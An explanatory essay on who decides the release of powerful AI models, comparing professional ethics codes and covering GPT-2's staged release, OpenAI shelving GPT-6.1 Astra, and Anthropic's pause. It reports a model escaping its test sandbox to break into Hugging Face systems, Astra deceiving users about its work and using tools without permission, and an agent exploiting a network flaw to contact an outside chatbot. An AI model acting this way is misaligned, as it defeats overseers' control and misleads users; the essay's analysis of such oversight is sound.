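# Should AI researchers decide how powerful AI is released? A comparison with the ethical codes of engineers and chemists

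## What is decided when a powerful AI is released, and who decides it?

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside its developer some form of access to it. The developer is the organisation that built the model, usually a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. AI researchers design, train and test models, and most of those who work on the strongest models are employees of the developers. A release can range from a trial with a few hospitals to a file that anyone may download. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, who gets access and on what conditions.

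The choice matters because people can often use the same ability for good or harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Engineers and chemists have handled dangerous products for much longer, and their professional bodies have written down what members owe the public. Whether AI researchers owe something similar depends partly on what they do in a release and how much of it they control.

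### The options, from internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four options are enough to show who can still change or withdraw access.

At the closed end, the developer keeps the model for its own staff. This is not strictly a release, but it can still be risky because staff may use the model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires a significant agent that only staff can use to go through the safety procedure if it substantially advances what AI can do. The developer can change an internal model or switch it off at any time, as long as nobody steals or leaks it.

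The next step is access for a few trusted partners, such as security firms or university laboratories. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can close a partner's account. If the partner holds a copy, the developer can rely on little more than a contract. Solaiman points out that users can share their log-in details or send the model to someone else, and that the developer cannot fully monitor this. A hosted model can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. The weights leaked 12 days later.

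The public reaches most of the strongest models through paid access. Customers use a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. They receive the model's answers but never hold the model itself. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a developer can then check who its customers are and restrict their access if necessary. It can also cap the number of requests, add filters or swap in a different model overnight. But it cannot take back what the model has already produced, so a customer who used it to write malicious code keeps the code.

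Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. The developer can later take down its download page and publish a safer successor, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, and their owners can weaken or remove safety controls such as content filters. There are also serious arguments for openness. Outside researchers can study an open model far more thoroughly, and Solaiman says one of the most prominent reasons for access is that it keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies.

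A developer can therefore open up a closed model at any time, but it cannot reverse an open release. For this reason, a developer can use staged release, putting out a smaller or more restricted version first and going further only if it finds little misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release also means that a release is seldom a single decision. If the earlier safety reports on an existing model no longer apply, OpenAI counts publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) as a new deployment.

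### How the decision passes through a company

OpenAI published its process for deciding on releases in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so details may change. The 2025 text is still useful because it specifies who does what.

Researchers build the model, and staff run automated tests on it. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to improve itself. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

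According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. "High" capability could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open a new route with no ready precedent. Both require adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in the Critical class. If the evidence is limited, the group can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work by outside specialists. It also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. Then it recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards and different conditions of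 access.

The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead and accepts the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A committee of the board of directors can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

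The executives also weigh questions that tests of a model's capabilities cannot answer. For example, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its protections must stay stronger than the rival's. The executives have to judge whether a rival has really released such a system and how OpenAI's response would affect the world.

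Researchers mainly supply the evidence. This gives them real influence, because a badly chosen test or a vague note in a report can let a dangerous model through. The framework also gives ordinary employees the right to request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, and a channel for raising concerns about breaches.

Management also decides how the testers are organised. In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither side disputes that senior staff in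 existing teams now divide the subjects among them, and OpenAI adds that its research leads in the three tested areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It is hard to judge from outside whether this is worse than having a single team, but the researchers who do the testing did not make the final decision.

Outsiders now do some of the assessment. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are taking part in a pilot to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

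Some important choices now come well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, has separate protections for research, for use by staff and for use by the public. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. Researchers probably have more say at these early points than at release, because they run the training.

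When people say that "the researchers decided" to release a model, it was usually the developer that decided. The two are easy to confuse because "developer" can mean a programmer as well as the organization that releases the model. The phrase is nearly accurate for BLOOM, an open language model built by more than 1,000 researchers in a project called BigScience. In a collective like this, the people who make the model and the body that releases it are largely the same, which is not the case at a large company.

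### Three parts of the ethical burden

The slip matters because it confuses three duties a person might have. The first is to look for the risks competently and report them honestly. The second is to decide whether and how to release the AI, and to accept the risk that remains. The third is to answer for the result, which includes explaining what happened, taking blame, and paying or losing one's post if the harm was avoidable.

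At OpenAI, testers, the Safety Advisory Group and, increasingly, outside assessors examine a system's risks, and the chief executive decides whether to release it, subject to the board. It is less clear who answers for any harm the system causes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. Both are companies, and responsibility for legal compliance is narrower than responsibility for a death. Solaiman calls it unclear who or what should be accountable when an AI system harms people. Researchers also disagree. In work that she cites, about half of those in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, thought professionals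 should be responsible for later misuse of a system released to the public.

A person can have a duty to investigate and report risks without having the authority to decide what to do about them. A surveyor who inspects a house owes the buyer a careful and truthful report, but has no say in whether the buyer signs. The duty comes from what the surveyor is able to see and from the buyer's reliance on it. A researcher who tests a model is in much the same position. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, while the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer cannot block the release. If people are later hurt, it would be odd to blame both equally, though the engineer might still have to answer for staying silent.

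An executive who cannot understand a test report is still responsible for the release decision, and therefore has a duty to ask what the report means. A researcher who falsified a result should answer for what followed from it, even if someone else approved the release.

### What a code of ethics is, and what it is not

Professions commonly write down duties of this kind in a code of ethics. Sampford and Breakey's *Ethics Codes* describes these codes as official, public documents that set out professionals' obligations, standards and principles. Frankel's *Professional codes* (1989) traces them to a tension between professions, which want to run their own affairs, and the public, which wants to hold them accountable.

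Frankel identified three kinds of professional code. An aspirational code states ideals for members to strive towards. An educational code helps them understand and interpret their work. A regulatory code sets rules that a professional body can use to monitor and discipline its members. Buwert (2017), in *Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations*, stresses that Frankel meant these as points on a continuum, and that a single code is likely to contain elements of all three.

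In a code for AI researchers, an aspirational clause might commit them to benefiting humanity. An educational clause might discuss a tester who finds a flaw the week before launch. A regulatory clause might require that tester to report the flaw in writing or face expulsion from the professional body. The regulatory clause defines the tester's duty most exactly, and that duty is to find and report flaws. A professional body can require its members to speak up, but it cannot by itself give them the power over release that their employer holds.

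Real codes vary a good deal in how much they require. Buwert compared the recurring themes in the codes of fourteen design organisations and found confidentiality in all fourteen, a general responsibility to society and to avoid harm in nine, and submission to disciplinary action in eight. Buwert warns against reading these counts as a ranking of what designers value. Kovac (2018), in *American Chemical Society Codes of Ethics*, judged the chemists' codes he examined to be largely aspirational.

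A code without penalties may still do some good. Frankel listed eight functions of professional codes, including supporting members who resist outside pressure, since it is easier to refuse an employer by citing a shared rule than a personal objection. He also listed less flattering functions, such as protecting a profession's entrenched biases.

A legislature makes law for everyone within its jurisdiction, and regulators and courts enforce it. A professional body writes a code for its members, and expulsion may be the worst penalty it can impose. A licence is legal permission to do certain work, so a person who loses it loses the right to practise. A licensing authority can tie a code to the licence by writing the code into its own rules. ASWB's *Professional regulation* reports that at a 2025 meeting of licensing boards, a speaker from the Canadian Association of Social Workers called the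 association's new code aspirational, and the discussion centred on a lawyer's question about whether anyone could enforce it.

A company policy is set by the employer, who can change it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is such a policy. OpenAI also wrote its Frontier Governance Framework and can reword it, but that document exists to satisfy statutes the company cannot repeal. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days.

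The difference is clearest when a researcher changes jobs, because the old employer's release policy stops applying, while a professional code still applies and may require something the new employer forbids. Kovac describes chemists as belonging at once to a country, an employer, a profession and the human community, each with its own claims on them. Under the American Chemical Society's code, members should serve the public interest and also protect their employer's legitimate interests, but each chemist has to work out what those duties mean.

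## What has happened when developers made the decision themselves?

Developers seldom disclose that they decided against releasing a model, but they have occasionally explained publicly why they were holding one back. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2 and again in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic did it in November 2026 with its new frontier models, the most capable it builds. The sample is one-sided, because companies don't announce that they released a model they should have kept, but in these cases the company's reasons are at least partly on record.

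### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text. It could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose in many styles. OpenAI published a paper about it but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. According to a retrospective by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI did this because people might use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI was worried about fake news stories, impersonation and automated spam, but admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

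OpenAI did publish a small version at once, with 124 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. In May the company said it would release the rest in stages, starting with a medium version of 355 million parameters. A large version of 774 million followed in August, and the full model in November. Between stages OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, and it gave a few outside research groups early access to the larger versions so they could study the risks.

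In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but misuse could have gone unnoticed, since a spammer who used GPT-2 had no reason to tell anyone. The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 of the large version already released. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further on their own writings to generate propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, which the company did not consider good enough to rely on alone. OpenAI therefore had reason to think that releasing the full model added little danger, but not that the model was harmless.

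While OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, other people were rebuilding it, and CSET counts several replications that succeeded in whole or in part. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking to the company and to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, young researchers from Brown University, published a version with 1.5 billion parameters in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. From then on, anyone who wanted a model of that kind could download one, even though OpenAI was still withholding its own.

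Many machine learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. According to CSET, they saw a deliberate effort to create hype, and some newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. They also thought the decision damaged the academic habit of openness. Scientists can normally repeat the work in a paper, but without the model, the data or the code, they had to take OpenAI's word for how well GPT-2 wrote and how dangerous that was. Withholding was also hardest on university groups with small budgets, while a government that wanted a model to write propaganda could pay to train one.

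People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. They wanted the field to develop norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and they were glad that someone had started, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Their argument has merit, because a company that practises on a weak model can make mistakes that do little harm, and it is late to start working out a procedure once a dangerous model arrives. But people who have heard an alarm about a harmless model may well ignore the next one.

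CSET sided with the defenders and called the discussion a step in the right direction, but acknowledged that the field had not agreed on firm norms by the end of 2019. Leahy's change of mind is the best evidence that the norm had some influence on people outside OpenAI. Its influence on him did not last long, as in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which later published larger language models with open weights.

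The fears about GPT-2 itself now look exaggerated. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size in a day for $672, and nobody would keep such a model secret today. The kind of misuse OpenAI described did come, but with later and much better models. Since 2024 the company has published reports on accounts it closed for using its models in scams and covert political campaigns, though it said in the first report that using the models had not gained the campaigns much of an audience. It is hard to say whether the staged release prevented anything, but the Brown version had been available for months without visible harm, which suggests there was little to prevent.

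### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2019 the worry was about what people would do with a model, but by 2026 developers also had to worry about what a model would do while carrying out a task. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was mainly a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. In August the company said it was tightening controls across its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

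Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a quotation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

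Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together than either is alone. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to repair a payment page, and the agent also logs in to a supplier's system that nobody had mentioned and changes something there. If it then reports that it only edited the page, the owner has no reason to look for the damage.

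OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Their evidence led the company's leaders, who had the authority to decide, to cancel a launch that was days or weeks away. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety.

The evidence came from OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people would want it to do. Outsiders know little about the results. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) repeated the Journal's report, which relied on an interview with Jain for its description of the faults. Outsiders know more about the model's predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public record of that model's tests, has sections on deceiving users about coding work, on obeying restrictions, and on alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and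 Apollo Research. OpenAI publishes such a card when it releases a frontier model, so the public may learn least about the models it shelves for failing tests.

### How outside scientists reacted

The next day the Science Media Centre, a British press office that gathers researchers' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In it, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter. Baronchelli argued that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, and asked why the standard should be different for an AI agent.

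The comparison works well for the narrow question of whether to sell a product with a known fault, but less well for the question of who decides that there is a fault. A carmaker does not set the legal standard for brakes, and an inspector with a test track can measure the stopping distance without the maker's help. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and chose the pass mark. Baronchelli acknowledged part of this difficulty, noting that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Baronchelli also pointed out that testing agents one at a time may not reveal how they behave in a group, a problem that does not arise with brakes.

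Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, called it great news that a company was willing to stop a release. But Barez wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and independent oversight, so that the decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope, so Barez had to infer it. Another objection, a technical one, was that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem can improve its scores without removing the cause. Outsiders therefore need evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests.

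Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield's Centre for Machine Intelligence, was the least impressed. Newman-Griffis considered the decision a welcome but small step, and wanted governments to lead clear regulation with enforceable boundaries. Newman-Griffis also thought that slowing down was beside the point, and that the more AI companies talked about it, the less changed. Baronchelli disagreed about slowing down, and wanted companies to slow deployment while risks remained unaddressed but continue the research. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown, but worried that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit.

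All three approved of the decision, but none could tell from the published evidence whether it was a close call. We would learn much more about OpenAI's standards if the model had only just failed, because almost any company would have held back a model that failed badly.

### The new review steps

OpenAI set out its revised procedure on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The details here come from a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to the public. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or cancel the release.

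The first of these steps may matter more than the second. A model works in isolation during research, but once staff use it for real work it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have behaved. It runs more tests before a public release. For its most capable models, these include tests by outside parties, and OpenAI also reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised while staff were using the model.

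OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage. The company is still reviewing itself, but its disclosure rules let any employee propose making an incident public, and the advisory group settles disagreements about whether to do so.

In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings on September 20 to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The account is more believable because it includes this unflattering delay. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two further barriers. It has also since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds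 of an order.

Outsiders have sometimes done more than read OpenAI's account. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigations. Outsiders have much more to investigate after a breach, which leaves traces and has a victim, than when a company quietly decides that a model is safe enough to release.

### Anthropic's pause

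On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as a first voluntary move towards laws he would like to see. Press reports conflated some of the delays.

The one that concerns release is a pause on the general release of new frontier models. It had already begun when Amodei wrote, and it has delayed some launches. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic paused because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for signs of abuse, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause is to last until they improve. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

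The six-week delay is different because it applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so the model does not exist yet. Amodei wanted the time mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and he was prepared to wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its procedures after a break-in.

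Amodei announced these decisions on behalf of the company, and the evidence for the release pause was Anthropic's assessment of its own classifiers. The quoted reason includes no figure, so a reader cannot tell whether the classifiers missed one dangerous request in ten or one in ten thousand, or what miss rate would be low enough to end the pause. Anthropic may have a sound reason to withhold some of this information, since a precise account of what a filter misses would help people get past it.

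Some outsiders can check Anthropic's reasons, at least partly. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them "employee-like access" to its models. Working inside the company, they could examine the classifier results and form their own view, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-2 in February 2019. But Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement, and the rest of the public depends on what the evaluators can publish.

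Critics thought the steps were too small and doubted the motives behind them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. The group considered six weeks very short because it thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

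Amodei's defence resembles the one that policy experts made for OpenAI in 2019. The argument, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is that a company that shows responsible practices are possible can push its rivals to adopt them, because they compete for staff and customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this effect exists but doubts that it outweighs the harm. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company at the front of the field also pushes everyone else to build stronger AI faster, and that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate.

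### What holding back costs, and who can check the reasons

A developer that holds back loses time to its competitors. OpenAI lost an October launch and Anthropic postponed several. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Safety work also takes people who could be building models. According to Nolan, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into such work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others.

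Giving up revenue does not prove that a company is sincere, though Amodei comes close to treating it as proof when he writes that Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, at many points. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing and sometimes does not, which seems fair. It is also hard for outsiders to calculate how much a company loses by holding a model back. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had made its stock market debut only eleven days before the announcement, after a share sale that raised $81 billion. Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the essay appeared. The rise does not show that investors were rewarding caution, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating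 all weekend. But it does mean that a company can hold a model back without alarming its shareholders, and possibly with some benefit to its reputation. The researchers who accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019 had much the same suspicion.

The reasons would matter less if outsiders could test them, but in one way testing them has become harder. In 2019, anyone who doubted OpenAI could rebuild GPT-2 for the price of a good car and check. Nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders who want to find out how often it lies about its work have to ask the company for access. If the model stays on OpenAI's servers, the harm its testers feared will not happen in public, so its absence will not show whether they were right or much too cautious.

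A company's restraint in one case is also weak evidence of the standard it usually applies. To judge whether OpenAI set the right standard, an outsider would need results from the same tests for the models that passed as well as the one that failed.

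## Why hold the researchers responsible at all?

The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra knew about its faults before anyone else did. Nobody needs a professional code to see why that might put them under an obligation to other people. One way to set out the argument is this:

1. Anyone who can foresee that their work may seriously harm others ought to take reasonable care to prevent it.
2. AI researchers help to cause the harm that a released model does, since they made the model what it is.
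3. They can foresee many of those harms, often earlier and in more detail than people outside the developer.
4. They can act on what they foresee before any law deals with it.
5. Therefore AI researchers ought to take reasonable care over what their models do after release, and they deserve part of the blame if they don't.

The conclusion leaves open how large that part is, and it gives researchers no authority to decide on a release. Few people would dispute the opening premise if it were about drivers or landlords. People start to disagree when it is applied to scientists, and when the harm depends on what somebody else does.

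### Recklessness and negligence

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) defends this duty for scientists in general. She borrows definitions of recklessness and negligence from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but ought to have known. Suppose a landowner burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to other people's land. The landowner was negligent if they never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if they knew the danger and lit it anyway. Either way, they are to blame for the damage, even though they didn't want it.

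A tester who never checks whether a coding model can break into a network, when testers at other companies routinely do, is much like the thoughtless landowner. A tester who sees the model break in and leaves that out of the report is worse. But they are at fault only if the risk is unreasonable. Douglas accepts that a driver may speed through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital. A model that finds software flaws also helps people repair them, so a researcher who helps release it, knowing that some users will abuse it, is not necessarily reckless.

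It is harder to say how much a scientist should foresee. The usual standard is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Douglas thinks it may be easier to apply to scientists than to the average citizen, because scientists work in close communities and routinely discuss the implications of their work. The standard is probably becoming even easier to apply to AI testers. Developers published much less about their tests in 2019, but they now publish long accounts, so anyone can look up what a competent tester in 2026 checks for.

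Douglas argues that being a scientist does not exempt someone from the duties other people have. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist, wrote in 1947 that people who take up the challenge of understanding nature can accept no handicaps. Douglas replies that nobody would hand over their children for chemical testing, however much scientists might learn from it, so knowledge does not outrank everything else. Some jobs do exempt people from certain duties. A defence lawyer, for example, may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, which Douglas thinks the rest of us would have to report. But this works only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering those crimes, and nobody has an equivalent job in science.

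An AI researcher at a large developer has a better reply than Bridgman had, because the company may well have somebody in that post. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks and the chief executive accepts or rejects them. This narrows what an individual tester has to worry about, but it can't remove the duty altogether, because the group works from reports that researchers write. Douglas points out that scientists make many consequential choices during a study, in how they adjust a method or classify a result, and that the published report may not show them. If a tester scores a half-finished break-in as a failure, the chief executive sees a reassuringly low number and can't tell that scoring it differently could have raised it.

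The best case for the premise about knowledge comes from the atomic bomb. Before the first test, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe calculated that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else but scientists immersed in the project could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. That is a fair question, but Bethe's calculation answered a question in physics and had no bearing on whether to use the bomb.

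Douglas also argues that scientists must either think about the consequences of their research themselves or lose their autonomy to others who do it for them, since an overseer would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it. This argument applies better to a university laboratory than to a company. OpenAI's researchers work under managers who can pause a training run or cancel a launch, so they have less autonomy to lose. But Douglas derives the duty to consider consequences from what every person owes to others, so it applies to employees however much autonomy they have.

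Official opinion has moved towards this view. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, reports that recent statements on scientists' duties link freedom of research with social responsibility, whereas the predominant view in the second half of the twentieth century treated the two as opposed.

### Acting before the law does

Soon after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, Libertarianism.org published an essay called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*. It argued mainly that policymakers move too slowly to regulate new technologies adequately, so researchers have to make decisions like OpenAI's. It added that journalists have an incentive to sensationalise AI and that policymakers know too little about it. Biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had faced such questions for years, and the essay argued that AI researchers had no reason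 to leave them to others.

The slowness of law is a good reason for somebody to act in the meantime, but not a reason to single out researchers. An executive or a board can also act before a legislature does, and usually with more effect. The argument therefore also needs the premise that researchers know more. It weakens as laws arrive. By 2026 OpenAI had to comply with a California statute on frontier AI that did not exist when the essay appeared. The argument still has some force, because a law can require testing in general terms, but a person still has to notice a new kind of fault in the week it turns up.

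The essay is less sweeping than its title. It calls for researchers to act together with people who understand the social implications of their work. It concedes that withholding GPT-2 would not stop others from building something similar and would only slightly raise the cost of doing so. Its argument for restrictions is that they could force researchers to confront what their work might do.

### Harm that other people choose to do

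Some scientists say that they only develop the technology and that society decides how to use it, as Douglas described in the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014). This argument has some merit. When a burglar forces a window with a crowbar, we blame the burglar, not the maker of the crowbar. If makers were held responsible for everything their customers did, hardly anyone would make anything.

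Douglas would judge makers by what they could easily have foreseen. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* applies this to experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Anyone who released such a virus on the public would deserve the most blame, but the scientists who worked out how to make it might deserve some too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. They could not excuse themselves by saying that they never intended the misuse, or that keeping the virus secure was somebody else's job.

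The test has to be specific, because almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough, as with criminals using email. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the researcher could foresee a particular kind of serious harm, estimate roughly how likely it was, and do something to reduce it. The people who tested Astra could, because they had measured its ability to break into well-protected systems, but a student of neural networks in the 1970s could not have done so for today's models. GPT-2 falls in between, because OpenAI foresaw the right kinds of misuse but expected them from a model that was too weak. A researcher who had insisted on blocking its release would have been acting conscientiously but, as far as anyone can tell, would have been wrong about the danger.

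The reply that other people chose the harm also fails when nobody chose it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model used outside tools without permission. If an agent damages a supplier's records while its owner believes it is repairing a web page, nobody used it to do harm. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of the researchers surveyed objected to any talk of AI "decisions", because people had decided how to train, evaluate and deploy the system.

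### "If I don't, someone else will"

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind today's neural networks, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

This prediction was quite plausible. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with two others for work on neural networks, so he was not alone in the field. The philosophical question is what follows if the prediction is true.

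In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures a person's effect in a job as the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker's contribution is one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If an engineer turns down a post at a petrochemical company, somebody else will take it and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide as before.

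Refusing to work on an AI model therefore achieves least when a capable replacement is ready to start and rival developers are close behind. Both conditions often hold. Withholding the full GPT-2, for example, gained OpenAI only about six months. But the method can also give the opposite answer. If a careful tester resigns and a careless one takes over, the developer may release a model with a fault that the careful tester would have caught. The careful tester then has a reason to stay, even though the developer can fill the job.

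The philosopher Jonathan Glover had examined the excuse in 1975, using the case of someone who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, describes Glover as defending the view that only consequences matter. On that view, an act that makes no difference at all is not wrong. But Glover thought people often misjudge whether their acts make a difference, partly because they overlook indirect effects. For example, when people stop voting for a party that always loses, it loses by more, and each withheld vote contributes to the decline. Restraint in AI can also have indirect effects. Connor Leahy would have had no reason to keep his copy of GPT-2 private if OpenAI had published the full model at once. OpenAI's example did have an effect, but a small one, since it didn't stop the two researchers at Brown.

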